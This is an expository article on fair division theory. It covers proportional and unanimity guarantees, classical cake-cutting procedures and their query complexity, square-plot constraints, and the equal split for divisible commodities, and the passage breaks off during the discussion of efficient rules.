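# Proportional and Unanimity Fair Shares: When Everyone Can Be Guaranteed an Equal Share

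## What a guaranteed share is, and why the unanimity level caps it

Fair division is the study, in economic theory and mathematics, of how people with equal rights to something can split it among themselves. The mathematical theory goes back to the Second World War, when the Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus, Bronisław Knaster and Stefan Banach began to work on the problem. MacTutor's *Knaster*, an article in an online archive on the history of mathematics, introduces the problem with an inheritance. If parents leave money to three children, each child takes a third. If they leave the family home, which can't be cut into three, it is much less clear how to settle the inheritance fairly.

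Suppose the estate contains money, a house, some land and a piano, and none of the three heirs knows what the others want. A guarantee, or fair share, is a promise that a notary can make to each heir at the outset about what they will receive. The promise may depend on the heir's own tastes and on the number of heirs, but not on the tastes of the other two. The notary must also be able to keep all three promises at once, whatever the heirs' tastes turn out to be.

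### Agents, preferences and two tests of a division

The *agents* are the n people with equal rights to the resource. The resource may be divisible, like money, land or flour, or indivisible, like a house or a piano.

An agent's preferences are *ordinal* if they only rank the possible shares. For example, Ann prefers the piano to the car. A *utility* function u assigns a number to each share, such as 900 to the piano and 600 to the car. Often the numbers only represent the ranking, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. *Fair Allocation Rules* (Thomson 2007), a long survey of the field, relies almost entirely on rankings.

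Sometimes the numbers carry more information. Utility is *additive* if the value of a collection is the sum of the values of its parts, so that the piano and the car together are worth 1,500 to Ann. Utility for a pair of shoes is not additive, because one shoe alone is worth almost nothing. Utility is *quasi-linear* if welfare equals the money value of the goods received plus the cash received. If Ann gets the piano and owes her brother 200, her welfare is then 700, and each unit of cash that one agent pays another moves one unit of welfare between them.

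A division is *efficient* if no other division makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Splitting everything equally can be inefficient. In an example from *On the fair division of a random object* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy, 2019), Ann likes oranges and dislikes apples, and Bob has the opposite tastes. Tomorrow they will receive one fruit, which is equally likely to be an orange or an apple. Cutting it in half is fair whichever fruit arrives, but both do better on average if they agree today that Ann will get the fruit if it is an orange and Bob will get it if it is an apple.

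The other common test is *no-envy*, which the economist Duncan Foley proposed in 1967. It requires that no agent prefer another agent's share to her own. Applying it requires knowing what everybody received, whereas an agent can check whether the notary kept a guarantee by looking only at her own share.

### The definition of a guarantee

Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2020), in *Guarantees in Fair Division*, define a guarantee as a function Γ that assigns a welfare level Γ(u; n) to each utility function u and each number of agents n. Two agents with the same utility function are therefore guaranteed the same welfare. The function must also be feasible, meaning that for every *profile* (a list of utility functions u₁, …, uₙ that the model allows), the resource can be divided into shares S₁, …, Sₙ such that uᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ Γ(uᵢ; n) for every agent i.

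The function Γ is fixed before anyone knows the profile. The division is chosen afterwards and may depend on the whole profile. Babaioff and Feige (2022), in *Fair Shares*, compare this to a contract between each agent and the allocator, who carries out the division. The agent reports her preferences, and the allocator owes her a share that she values at the promised level or higher. Feasibility means that the allocator can honour all n contracts together.

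The condition is simpler with quasi-linear utility and cash. Cash can transfer utility freely between agents, so the guarantees Γ(u₁; n), …, Γ(uₙ; n) only need to add up to no more than the largest total utility that any assignment of the goods can produce.

If the resource consists of desirable things, guaranteeing agents nothing is always feasible but useless. The interesting guarantees are the *tight* ones. A guarantee is tight if raising it for any preference would make it infeasible for some group of agents.

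### The proportional share and the unanimity utility

An agent's equal share can be defined in two ways. The *proportional share* is one nth of the value that the agent puts on the whole resource, u(whole)/n. The *unanimity utility* is the highest welfare level that all n agents could reach together if they all had this agent's preferences. This level, una(u; n), is the maximum, over all divisions of the resource into n shares, of the value under u of the worst share. In *Fair Division of Manna*, Moulin (2016) states the associated fairness test, that each agent should do no worse than they would if everyone were like them and all were treated equally.

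Under additive utility, the proportional share and the unanimity utility usually coincide. In any division the values of the n shares add up to u(whole), so the worst share is worth at most u(whole)/n. If the resource is finely divisible, or if the agents can even out the shares with cash, some division makes all n shares worth exactly that much. Otherwise the two can differ. If two heirs have no money and care only about a single house, each has a proportional share of half the house's value and a unanimity utility of zero.

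Additivity also means that an agent who envies no one gets at least the proportional share. If Ann values no share more than her own, then hers is worth at least the average to her, which is u(whole)/n. The converse fails with three or more agents. With three, for example, Ann may value her own share at a third of the whole and her brother's at half, so she gets her proportional share but still envies him.

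When utility is not additive, the proportional share and the unanimity utility can differ widely. *Fair Division with money and prices* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2022) illustrates this with two extreme characters, Frugal and Greedy, who divide two or more identical goods with cash. Frugal gets utility 1 from any one good and nothing more from further goods. Greedy gets utility 1 from the complete set and 0 from anything less. Both value the whole at 1, so with two agents each has a proportional share of 1/2. Two Frugals could each take one good and reach utility 1, so Frugal's unanimity utility is 1. Two Greedies can do no better than to have one take everything and pay the other 1/2, so Greedy's unanimity utility is 1/2.

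The proportional share has a further problem when preferences are only rankings, because it depends on which utility function represents them. Suppose four agents share one kilo of flour, and one of them simply prefers more flour to less. If her utility from x kilos is x, a quarter of the total value is 1/4, which she reaches with 250 grams. If the economist represents the same ranking by the square root of x, a quarter of the total value is still 1/4, but she reaches it with only 62.5 grams. The unanimity utility avoids this problem. Four agents like her would each get 250 grams, so her unanimity utility is equivalent to 250 grams of flour under either function.

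### Why no guarantee can exceed the unanimity utility

The central argument is short and needs no assumptions about additivity, convexity or divisibility. Let Γ be any guarantee, and fix a utility function u and a number n.

1. Consider the profile in which all n agents have the utility function u. The model allows u, so it allows this profile.
2. Γ is feasible at every profile, including this one. So there is a division S₁, …, Sₙ with u(Sᵢ) ≥ Γ(u; n) for every i.
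3. In particular, the worst of these shares is worth at least Γ(u; n) under u.
4. By definition, una(u; n) is the highest value that the worst share can have in any division. So the worst share in this division is worth at most una(u; n).
5. Therefore Γ(u; n) ≤ una(u; n).

Suppose three heirs inherit a house and can pay each other in cash, and one of them values the house at 300,000. Her unanimity utility is 100,000. The notary cannot promise 120,000 to anyone with her valuation, because if the other two also value the house at 300,000, the notary would owe 360,000 and have only 300,000 to hand out. She may be the only one who values it so highly, but the notary does not know that when making the promise.

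If the unanimity utility is feasible at every profile, it is therefore the only tight guarantee. Any other guarantee is at or below it for every preference and strictly below it for at least one, so it can be raised there. *Tight Guarantees in the Commons* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2026) states the same fact for a more abstract model in which agents share the output of a common technology.

When the unanimity utility is not feasible, there is no best guarantee. The reason is easy to see in the setting Babaioff and Feige study, which has indivisible goods and no cash. Suppose the allocator promises una(u; n) to every agent with a particular utility function u, and nothing to anyone else. This guarantee is feasible, because the allocator can divide the resource in the way that is best for u and hand out the pieces in any order. There is one such guarantee for every u, and a guarantee at least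 as good as all of them would have to give everyone the unanimity utility, which is infeasible by assumption. Choosing among guarantees therefore means deciding whose preferences deserve the higher promise.

### What remains to prove in each model

The upper bound is easy to prove. It is harder to show that the bound is attainable when preferences differ, and the proof depends on the model. For a cake with additive utilities, one has to find a division that gives each agent one nth of the cake by her own measure. For ordinary divisible commodities, everyone can receive one nth of everything, so one only has to prove that the unanimity utility is no higher than the value of that bundle. This holds if preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two. For indivisible goods with cash and additive utilities, one has to find transfers that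 bring every agent up to one nth by her own measure.

Frugal and Greedy show that the attempt can fail. Their unanimity utilities add up to 3/2, but the largest total utility they can get by sharing the goods is 1, because Greedy needs the complete set and Frugal needs one piece of it. Cash transfers between them cannot make up the difference, because they do not change the total.

### Safe strategies

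So far, a guarantee has meant that a suitable division exists. In practice, agents take part in a procedure, such as an auction, a vote or cutting a cake, and each chooses how to behave in it. In their 2022 paper, Bogomolnaia and Moulin call a strategy *safe* if it gives the agent the highest worst-case utility when all other agents play against her after seeing her move. That worst-case utility is the guarantee that the procedure implements.

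The oldest example is the two-person rule in which one agent cuts the cake and the other chooses. The cutter's safe strategy is to make two pieces she values equally, since she then gets half the value whichever piece remains. If she knows that the other agent loves marzipan, she might put the marzipan on a small piece and hope to keep the large one. This can get her more than half, but if her information is wrong, she ends up with the small piece.

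Any feasible guarantee yields such a procedure. The agents report their preferences, and the procedure picks a division in which everyone receives the promised level according to her report. An agent who reports truthfully is therefore sure to receive her guarantee. Babaioff and Feige point out that agents who play strategically also get at least their guarantees in any pure Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing her own strategy alone. An agent who got less would switch to the truth.

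If each agent is promised her unanimity utility, lying cannot guarantee her more than telling the truth does. Suppose an agent with utility u claims to have v, and all the others really do have v. The allocator may then use the division that is best for v and distribute its n shares in any order. By the definition of una(u; n), at least one of those shares is worth no more than una(u; n) to the agent who lied, and she may receive that share. Babaioff and Feige prove this for indivisible goods. An agent who knows the others' reports or the details of the allocator's method may still find a profitable lie.

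However, reporting complete preferences is burdensome. With m indivisible goods, an agent who values combinations in arbitrary ways has to report 2ᵐ − 1 numbers, which is 1,023 for ten goods. She also reveals information that she might prefer to keep private for later bargaining. Much of the literature therefore looks for procedures that implement a good guarantee with short messages, and the cutting rule is popular partly because a single cut reveals little about an agent's preferences.

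### Worst-case welfare as a test of fairness

One reason to judge a procedure by its worst outcome for each agent is that she has to agree to it knowing her own tastes but perhaps nothing about those of the others. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2020) argue that this worst-case benchmark matters more the more risk averse she is and the less she knows. Their argument has less force for agents who know each other well, such as siblings who grew up together.

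A second reason is that the test never compares one person's welfare with another's. Thomson classes guarantees among the requirements that apply agent by agent. The test compares each agent's share with a benchmark built from her own preferences, so nobody needs to decide whether Ann enjoys a piano more than Bob does.

The test also excludes some unfair rules by itself, which not every fairness axiom does. Moulin's example is the rule that puts the agents in a fixed order and gives everything to the first. It passes several reasonable tests: nobody loses if the resource grows, no existing agent gains if a newcomer arrives, and the others' shares stay the same if someone leaves with her share. But the last agent gets nothing, which any guarantee above zero rules out.

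The guarantee does not determine how to divide the gains above it, which can be large. In one case of another of Moulin's examples, three agents share three kilos of apples and three kilos of berries. One agent gets utility 2 from a kilo of apples and 1 from a kilo of berries. The other two get 1 from a kilo of apples and 2 from a kilo of berries. An equal split gives everyone one kilo of each, worth 3, which is the unanimity utility for all three.

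One well-known rule gives the agents equal budgets of play money and sets prices at which their total demand equals the supply. The apple lover then gets all the apples and the others get half of the berries each, for utilities of 6, 3 and 3. Another rule picks an efficient division in which each agent is as well off as she would be with some fraction of the whole resource, the same for everyone. Here that fraction is 40 percent, and all three agents reach 3.6. The apple lover, whose taste is rare, gets the entire gain over the guarantee of 3 under the first rule, while all three agents gain equally under the second. Both divisions are efficient and envy-free, and both meet the guarantee.

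## Dividing a cake: one nth of the whole for everyone

Steinhaus published the oldest of the classical models, now called cake cutting, in 1948. The cake stands for any resource that people can cut wherever they like and whose parts they may value differently, such as a plot of land or the hours of use of a shared machine. In this model, the notary can use any of several simple procedures to guarantee every heir one nth of the cake by that heir's own measure.

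### The model

The simplest cake is the interval from 0 to 1, like a long loaf. Agent i assigns a value vᵢ(S) to every part S, scaled so that the whole cake is worth 1 to her. A share may be one interval or several separate ones.

The model assumes that these values are additive, so cutting a piece in two doesn't change its total value. This would not hold for an agent who needs a piece large enough to build a house on. The model also assumes that no single point has positive value, so an agent can make a piece worth slightly more or less by moving the knife a little. A diamond ring baked into the cake would violate this second assumption.

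### One agent can always cut n equal pieces

Let F(x) be the value to Ann of the part of the cake from 0 to x. F starts at 0, ends at 1 and never jumps, because a jump at x would mean that the point x had positive value by itself. By the intermediate value theorem, F takes every value in between. So there are points x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ with F(x₁) = 1/n, F(x₂) = 2/n and so on. These points cut the cake into n pieces, and by additivity Ann values each piece at 1/n.

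With additive values, the worst of n shares is worth at most one nth of the whole, and these n pieces reach that bound. Every agent's unanimity utility is therefore exactly 1/n.

Some cakes, such as a landscape, have no natural left-to-right order. For these, Bogomolnaia and Moulin use a theorem of Aleksei Lyapunov, which implies that the values an agent gives to the parts of a cake fill a whole interval. Some part is therefore worth exactly 1/n of the whole to her. She sets it aside and repeats the step on the rest with n − 1 in place of n, until she has n parts of equal value.

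Lyapunov's theorem also holds for several agents at once, and this gives a proof that 1/n is feasible for everyone. Each part S of the cake has a list of values (v₁(S), …, vₙ(S)), one for each agent. The theorem implies that the set of all such lists is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. It contains (0, …, 0), from the empty part, and (1, …, 1), from the whole cake, so it also contains (1/n, …, 1/n). Some part is therefore worth exactly 1/n to every agent. Setting it aside and repeating the argument produces n pieces, each worth 1/n to every agent, so it does not matter who gets which. Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier published this result in 1961.

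The proof does not show where to cut. In general, no finite number of questions about the agents' values can locate such a division, and the number of cuts it needs may grow with the square of n. Practical procedures require only that each agent's own piece be worth 1/n to her, whatever it is worth to the others.

### Procedures that secure one nth

With two agents, *divide and choose* guarantees each at least half. The cutter divides the cake into two pieces she values equally, so she gets half whichever piece is left. The chooser takes the piece he prefers, which is worth at least half to him because his values for the two pieces add up to 1.

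Steinhaus found a version for three. One agent cuts three pieces that she values equally, and each of the others names all the pieces that are worth at least a third to him. If the two can receive different pieces from their lists, they do, and the cutter takes the last one. Otherwise both have named the same single piece. The cutter then takes one of the other two pieces, which both of them value at less than a third. What is left is worth more than two thirds to each, and they share it by divide and choose. According to Macmillan's *Cake-Division Procedures*, a textbook chapter, Steinhaus could not extend this to four people and passed the problem on to Banach and Knaster, who solved it in the mid-1940s by a different route. (Harold Kuhn extended Steinhaus's own method to any number of agents in 1967.)

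Banach and Knaster's procedure is the *last diminisher*:

1. The first agent marks off a piece of the cake.
2. The piece goes to each of the other agents in turn. Each may trim it, returning the trimmings to the cake, or pass it on unchanged.
3. The last agent to have cut the piece takes it and leaves.
4. The remaining agents do the same with the rest of the cake, and the last one takes whatever is left.

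An agent's safe strategy is to mark off a piece she values at exactly 1/n of the original cake, trim any piece she values at more than that down to 1/n, and pass on any other piece. Suppose that k agents remain and that Ann, who follows this strategy, values the remaining cake at k/n or more, as she does at the start, when k = n. If she is the last to cut the piece, she gets 1/n. If someone else gets it, it is worth at most 1/n to her, because she either cut it to that value or passed on it because it was worth no more, and later trimming can only have shrunk it. Then k − 1 agents remain, and she values what is left at (k − 1)/n or more. If she is the last one left, she takes a remainder worth at least 1/n.

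This argument holds however the other agents behave. Steinhaus wrote that even a conspiracy of all the others, acting against their own interests, could not harm a partner who kept to the method.

Dubins and Spanier's *moving knife* is a continuous version of the same procedure. A knife moves across the cake from left to right. Whoever first calls "stop" gets the part to the left of the knife and leaves, and the knife moves on for the others. An agent's safe strategy is to call when she values the part to the left at exactly 1/n. If she calls earlier, she gets less than 1/n, and if she waits longer, she risks someone else leaving with a piece she values at more than 1/n, which could leave too little for her.

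### A worked example

Ann, Bob and Cem share a cake made of three equally wide layers, side by side. The layers are worth 6, 3 and 3 to Ann, 2, 8 and 2 to Bob, and 4, 4 and 4 to Cem. Each values the whole cake at 12 and is guaranteed a piece worth at least 4. Value is spread evenly within each layer, and the knife's position is the number of layers it has passed.

In the first round, Ann reaches 4 at position 4/6 = 0.667. Cem would reach it at 1 and Bob at 1.25, so Ann calls first and leaves with her piece.

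The knife continues from 0.667. The rest of the first layer is worth 0.667 to Bob, so he needs another 3.333 from the second, which is worth 8 to him in full. He reaches 4 at position 1.417, before Cem would at 1.667, so Bob takes the piece. Cem gets everything from 1.417 to 3, which is worth 6.33 to him.

| | Ann's piece (0 to 0.667) | Bob's piece (0.667 to 1.417) | Cem's piece (1.417 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
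| Value to Ann | **4** | 3.25 | 4.75 |
| Value to Bob | 1.33 | **4** | 6.67 |
| Value to Cem | 2.67 | 3 | **6.33** |

All three get their guaranteed share, but Cem gets the whole surplus, only because he is the last one left. If the knife starts from the right, Cem calls first and gets 4, Bob calls next and gets 4, and Ann gets 7.5.

Bob could have done better without any risk. After Ann leaves, he values the remaining cake at 10.67, and divide and choose would guarantee him half. If he and Cem each wait until the knife reaches half of the remaining cake by their own measure, Bob calls at 1.583 and gets a piece worth 5.33 to him, and Cem gets one worth 5.67. An agent who recalculates her share after each round still secures 1/n of the original cake, and more if the pieces already taken were worth little to her.

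The division in the table is also inefficient. Bob's piece includes a strip of the first layer, one third of a layer wide. If he exchanges it for an equally wide strip of the second layer from Cem's piece, Cem loses nothing and Bob gains 2. The moving knife can only produce pieces that lie in order along its path, so it can't produce divisions like the one that results from this exchange.

### Halving

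In the last diminisher and the moving knife, one agent leaves in each round. Shimon Even and Azaria Paz published a faster method in 1984. Suppose the number of agents, n, is a power of two. Each agent marks the point that splits the cake into two parts she values equally. The procedure cuts the cake so that n/2 of the marks lie at or to the left of the cut and n/2 at or to the right. The agents with the left-hand marks share the left part, the others share the right part, and each group repeats the procedure.

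The safe strategy is to mark the true halfway point. If Ann's mark is at or to the left of the cut, the left part contains everything up to her mark, so it is worth at least half to her. She then shares a part worth at least half of the cake with n/2 − 1 others. After the next round she shares at least a quarter with n/4 − 1 others, and when she is alone, her piece is worth at least 1/n. If the number of agents is odd, they mark the point that divides the value in proportion to the sizes of the two groups. Ann, Bob and Cem would each first mark one third.

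### How many questions a procedure has to ask

Computer scientists compare such procedures in the Robertson–Webb model, named after two mathematicians who wrote a textbook on cake cutting. A procedure starts with no information about the agents' values and can obtain it only through two types of query. In a *cut query*, an agent marks the point up to which the cake is worth a given amount to her. In an *evaluation query*, she reports how much the cake is worth to her up to a given point.

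The last diminisher procedure uses only cut queries. In each round, every remaining agent marks the point where her piece would reach 1/n, and the agent with the leftmost mark takes her piece. This takes n + (n − 1) + … + 2 marks, roughly n²/2. In halving, each agent makes one mark in each of log₂ n rounds, for n log₂ n marks in total. With 1,024 agents, the last diminisher takes 524,799 marks and halving takes 10,240.

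Gerhard Woeginger and Jiří Sgall proved in 2007 that, if both types of question count, no deterministic procedure that gives each agent a single interval can improve on halving by more than a constant factor. They constructed cakes for which only one left-to-right order of the agents gives everybody 1/n. If the procedure asks an agent where her value reaches i/n, the answer reveals only whether she comes before, at or after the i-th place in that order. There are n! orders to distinguish, and a question with three possible outcomes may leave a third of the remaining ones possible. The procedure therefore needs about log₃(n!) questions, which grows in proportion to n log n. For 1,024 agents this is about 5,500, a little more than half of what halving uses.

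In *Cake Cutting Really Is Not a Piece of Cake*, Edmonds and Pruhs proved that every deterministic procedure needs on the order of n log n questions, even if shares may consist of many intervals and the procedure only has to be approximately fair. Arndt, Pruhs and Tran (2026) proved in *An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake* that randomized procedures also need on the order of n log n questions on average, at least when each agent must get a single interval.

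The two types of query need not be weighted equally, however. Early researchers cared mainly about cuts, and Even and Paz conjectured in 1984 that no deterministic procedure could guarantee everyone one nth of the cake with a number of cut queries proportional to n. Arndt, Im and colleagues (2026) set out to prove this conjecture but instead refuted it in *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake*.

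Older procedures ask all the agents about one point before moving on to another, while the new one asks one or two agents about many points. Suppose it finds an agent, say Ann, and a number j such that, from left to right, at least j others reach a value of j/n no later than Ann does, and at least n − j − 1 others reach (j + 1)/n no earlier than she does. Ann could then take the piece between her j/n and (j + 1)/n marks, leaving j agents to share the cake on its left and n − j − 1 to share the cake on its right.

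This fails if both of Bob's marks lie strictly inside Ann's piece, since he would then consider the cake on either side too small for the group sharing it. But whenever there is an agent like Bob, there is another whose marks lie on or outside the ends of Ann's piece and who would be satisfied on either side. Arndt and colleagues show that this second agent's flexibility makes a fair division possible, and they modify how the procedure splits the cake so that it finds one. The number of cut queries per split grows only with the logarithm of the smaller group's size, and the total is proportional to n. But the procedure also needs on the order of n² evaluation queries, so the n log n bound on all queries together still stands.

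### One nth and envy

As the first section showed, an envy-free division gives everybody at least 1/n when values are additive. For two agents the converse also holds, since an agent with at least half the value leaves at most half to the other. For three agents it can fail, as in the table above. Ann and Bob both have their guaranteed 4, but Ann values Cem's piece at 4.75 and Bob values it at 6.67. Recalculating after each round removes Bob's envy, because he then gets half of what he and Cem divide. Ann would still envy Cem, whose piece she would value at 4.25, and she has no say in how the others cut the cake after she leaves.

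Ruling out envy takes many more questions. Every deterministic envy-free procedure needs at least on the order of n² questions. The first procedure with a known limit on the number of questions for any number of agents could require super-exponentially many, and a recent improvement still needs exponentially many.

### When everybody can get more than one nth

In his 1948 article Steinhaus remarked, crediting Knaster, that if at least two agents value the cake differently, some division gives everybody more than 1/n. Dubins and Spanier proved this in 1961 for additive values in which no single point has value. The result contradicts the common belief that differences of taste make fair division harder. The disagreement can be arbitrarily small, but there must be some, because agents with identical values cannot all get more than 1/n.

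With two agents, it is often easy to see where the surplus comes from. After Ann leaves in the example, Bob marks the middle of the remaining cake at 1.583 and Cem marks it at 1.833. Any cut between the marks gives both more than half if Bob takes the left piece and Cem the right. With a cut at 1.7, Bob gets 6.27 instead of 5.33 and Cem gets 5.2 instead of 4.67.

This doesn't work if the marks coincide. Suppose that Cem shares the original cake with Dora, who values the three layers at 3, 6 and 3. They disagree about the middle layer, but both put the halfway point at its centre. Moving a single cut to either side of the centre leaves one part that both value at less than half, so they need more than one cut if both are to get more than half.

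In 1986 Douglas Woodall published a procedure that handles such cases. Applied to Cem and Dora, it works as follows:

1. Find a part on which they disagree. The middle layer is worth 1/2 of the cake to Dora and 1/3 to Cem.
2. Choose a fraction between the two values, such as 2/5. Dora cuts the middle layer into 2 pieces that she values equally and the rest of the cake into 5 − 2 = 3 such pieces. The pieces of the middle layer are worth 1/4 each to her, and the others 1/6.
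3. To Cem, the pieces of the middle layer are worth 1/6 each and the others 2/9. Dora receives one piece of the middle layer, and Cem receives one of the others. Each now prefers the piece they received to the one the other received.
4. They share everything else by divide and choose, which gives each at least half of it.

Dora ends up with at least 13/24 of the cake and Cem with at least 19/36, both slightly more than half.

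Ann can now join as a third agent. Dora and Cem each cut their own share into 11 pieces that they value equally, and Ann takes her favourite 4 from each. This gives her at least 4/11 of everything, which is more than a third. Dora and Cem each keep 7/11 of their previous value, which leaves them with at least 0.344 and 0.335. The numbers 4 and 11 are chosen because 4/11 is just above a third, so the earlier surplus is enough to keep Dora and Cem above a third too. The same step works for a fourth agent and so on, with finer and finer cuts.

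None of this raises the guarantee, because the size of the surplus depends on how much the agents disagree.

### When the pieces must have a certain size or shape

So far, a share could be any part of the cake. The guarantee still holds under some restrictions on the pieces. The last diminisher, moving knife and halving methods can all give each agent a single interval with n − 1 cuts in total, the fewest possible.

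The guarantee also holds if all the shares must have the same length, as when colleagues divide a working day into equal amounts of time. With two agents, Ann can slide a window covering half the cake's length from the left end to the right. If she values the left half at a, the window's value to her changes continuously from a to 1 − a, so at some position it is exactly 1/2. Bob then chooses between the window and the rest, and Ann takes what he leaves. This requires two cuts instead of one.

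For n agents, Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026), in *Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting*, prove that 2n − 2 cuts are always enough and sometimes necessary. They are necessary, for example, if all the agents value only the first nth of the cake, and value it evenly. Each agent must then get the same length of the valuable part and make up the rest of their length from the worthless part. Both parts are therefore divided among all n agents, which takes at least n − 1 cuts in each. The sliding window also has to move continuously. Kawase and colleagues show that no finite procedure with cut and evaluation queries can always find an exact division of this type, even for two agents with identical values, although a finite procedure can come as close as desired.

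Restrictions on shape cause more problems. The usual procedures, applied to land, produce parallel strips, and a strip 10 metres wide and a kilometre long is a full hectare that is hard to build on. Even divide and choose can go wrong. In an example from Segal-Halevi and Nitzan's *Cake Cutting*, the chooser wants to build a hotel by the sea on the northern shore of an island. If the cutter draws the line just south of the shore, the chooser must pick between a strip too narrow for a hotel and a large area without access to the sea.

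*Fair and Square* (Segal-Halevi, Nitzan and colleagues, 2015) studies how much each agent can be guaranteed when everyone needs a square plot. An agent's utility is then the value of the best square inside her share, so utility is not additive. If only area matters, a 10-by-20 rectangle is worth 100, because the largest square in it is 10 by 10, but two such rectangles joined along their long sides form a square worth 400.

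Suppose that two agents divide a square field, each must receive a square plot, and both care only about area. Any square plot with more than 1/4 of the area contains the centre of the field, and two separate plots can't both contain it. So no division can give both agents more than 1/4, although each could have 1/2 if rectangles were allowed.

For larger groups, the bound comes from a desert with small pools of water. The desert has walls on two sides that meet at a corner, and it extends without limit in the other directions. The agents care only about water, and all pools hold the same amount.

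- With two agents, there are three pools: one in the corner and one along each wall, both 10 kilometres from the corner. Every square that touches two pools contains the point 6 kilometres from each wall. Two separate squares can't both contain it, so one agent gets at most one pool, or 1/3 of the water.
- With three agents, shrink this whole arrangement until it fits into the space of the corner pool, and add two new pools at the old distance of 10 kilometres. There are now five pools. At most one square can hold water from two of the shrunken pools, and at most one can connect a new pool with any other. The third agent gets at most one pool, or 1/5.
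- Each additional agent requires another round of shrinking and two more pools, so n agents face 2n − 1 pools, and one of them gets at most 1/(2n − 1) of the water.

If the desert is a square with walls on all four sides, one more pool fits in the opposite corner, and the bound falls to 1/(2n).

The agents in these examples all have the same values, so the unanimity utility itself drops below 1/n. The size of the drop depends on where the value lies. Four agents who care only about the area of a square field can each get a square plot with a quarter of the area, which is the full 1/n.

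For the desert with two walls, Segal-Halevi and colleagues give a procedure that guarantees each agent 1/(2n − 1) whatever the agents' values, so the bound is exact. In a square field they can guarantee 1/(2n) if all agents have the same values, but only 1/(4n − 4) if the values differ. Both guarantees are 1/4 for two agents, but for three agents they are 1/6 and 1/8. The paper leaves open whether the best possible guarantee is lower when values differ.

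For two agents, such a procedure can start by dividing the field into four quadrants. Each agent values at least one quadrant at 1/4 or more, and if they can take different quadrants that meet this threshold, they do. Otherwise, the same quadrant is the only one that either agent values at 1/4 or more. Each agent then marks the smallest square in that corner of the field that is worth 1/4 to them, and the agent with the smaller square takes it. The other agent values that square at no more than 1/4, so the remaining L-shaped area is worth at least 3/4 to her. Three overlapping squares cover this area, so she values at least one of them at 1/4 or more.

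Allowing rectangles hardly helps if their elongation is limited. The bound for a square field is still 1/(2n − 1) whether the longer side can be up to twice or a thousand times the shorter one, because the pools can be made small enough for the bound to hold under any fixed limit. The guarantee returns to 1/n only when there is no limit.

When plots must be square and the field has an irregular shape, it may be impossible to guarantee everyone even a small fraction of the total value. If all the value of a circular island lies in a very thin strip along the shore, every square plot on it is nearly worthless, even to someone who has the island to herself. For such cases, Segal-Halevi and colleagues compare an agent's share with the value of the best square she could have if she were alone. They can then guarantee each of n agents at least 1/(8n − 6) of that value, with all the plots parallel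 to one another.

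## Dividing ordinary commodities: the equal split under convex preferences

People may value the parts of a cake very differently, but much of what they own in common comes in uniform commodities, such as flour, fuel or hours of work, where any kilo or hour is as good as another. An agent then cares only about how much of each commodity she gets. The proofs for cakes no longer apply, because her utility is usually not additive. Flour, for example, is worth more to someone who also has butter. But uniform commodities can be divided without any procedure by giving each of the n agents one nth of everything.

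### The model

Economists call this setting the Arrow–Debreu model, after Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, whose work in the 1950s shaped modern market theory. The n agents jointly own a bundle ω of K divisible commodities, such as 3 kilos of flour and 2 litres of oil. A division gives each agent i a bundle zᵢ, and the n bundles add up to ω. Each agent ranks all the bundles she could receive and cares only about her own. The *equal split* is the bundle ω/n, which contains one nth of each commodity.

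The model assumes that rankings are continuous and convex. Continuity implies that if Ann strictly prefers one bundle to another, she still does after a small enough change in either. Convexity implies that if Ann is indifferent between two loaves of bread and two pieces of cheese, she likes one of each at least as much. Convexity fails for someone who wants enough cloth for a blue suit or a grey one and has no use for half the cloth for each, a case covered in a later section.

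The model uses no information about how strongly Ann likes a bundle. Moulin explains that numbers for intensity make sense only if they are public information. If only Ann knows her tastes, nobody can check her claim to enjoy flour twice as much as Bob does, and an allocator who acted on such claims would reward exaggeration.

As the first section showed, "one nth of the value" has no meaning without intensities, because it changes with the function that represents Ann's ranking. But whether a share is at least as good to Ann as ω/n depends only on her ranking.

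### Why the unanimity utility equals the value of the equal split

If all n agents had Ann's preferences, each could take ω/n, so her unanimity utility is at least u(ω/n). The following argument, which Bogomolnaia and Moulin give in brief, shows that it is no higher, assuming there is some of every commodity.

1. The bundles that Ann strictly prefers to ω/n form a convex set, and ω/n is not in it. Some hyperplane (a line if there are two commodities, a plane if there are three) therefore passes through ω/n and leaves all these bundles on one side. In symbols, there are coefficients p₁, …, p_K, not all zero, such that p·z ≥ p·(ω/n) for every bundle z that she strictly prefers, where p·z stands for p₁z₁ + … + p_K z_K.
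2. No strictly preferred bundle lies on the hyperplane itself. If one did, then by continuity she would still prefer a bundle a tiny step across the hyperplane, which contradicts step 1.
3. So any bundle z with p·z ≤ p·(ω/n) is no better than ω/n to her.
4. In any division, the n shares add up to ω, so the n numbers p·zᵢ add up to p·ω, and their average is p·(ω/n). At least one of them is no higher than the average.
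5. By step 3, that share is no better to Ann than ω/n. The worst share of any division is therefore worth at most u(ω/n) to her.

Suppose Ann and Bob share a kilo of flour and a kilo of butter, and Ann's utility from x kilos of flour and y kilos of butter is x^(3/4)·y^(1/4). The hyperplane is then the line 3x + y = 2, which passes through the equal split, (½, ½). However they divide the goods, the values of 3x + y for the two shares add up to 4, so at least one share has a value of 2 or less. Ann's best bundle with 3x + y ≤ 2 is (½, ½), so her utility from that share is at most 0.5.

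Everyone can receive ω/n whatever the others want, so feasibility is immediate here, whereas it is the hard part of the cake model. The equal split is therefore the only tight guarantee under convex preferences.

The argument doesn't require that more be better, or that agents can throw away what they don't want. Suppose two colleagues must cover 10 hours of a night shift, and one of them would ideally work 3 hours, with every hour above or below that making her worse off. Her preferences are convex, and she prefers her equal split of 5 hours to any longer shift. In any division somebody works at least 5 hours, so if both colleagues had her preferences, no division could give both of them something they prefer to 5 hours.

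A shorter proof avoids the hyperplane. In any division, ω/n is the average of the n shares, and under convex preferences an average is at least as good as the worst of the bundles in it. The hyperplane is still useful because its coefficients behave like prices. At these prices, every bundle Ann prefers to the equal split costs more than the equal split.

### Efficient rules that keep the promise

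The equal split usually leaves room for trades that benefit both people. In the example with flour and butter, suppose Bob has the opposite tastes, with utility x^(1/4)·y^(3/4). With half a kilo of each, both have a utility of 0.5. If Ann gives Bob a quarter kilo of butter for a quarter kilo of flour, she has (¾, ¼) and he has (¼, ¾), and both utilities rise to about 0.57.

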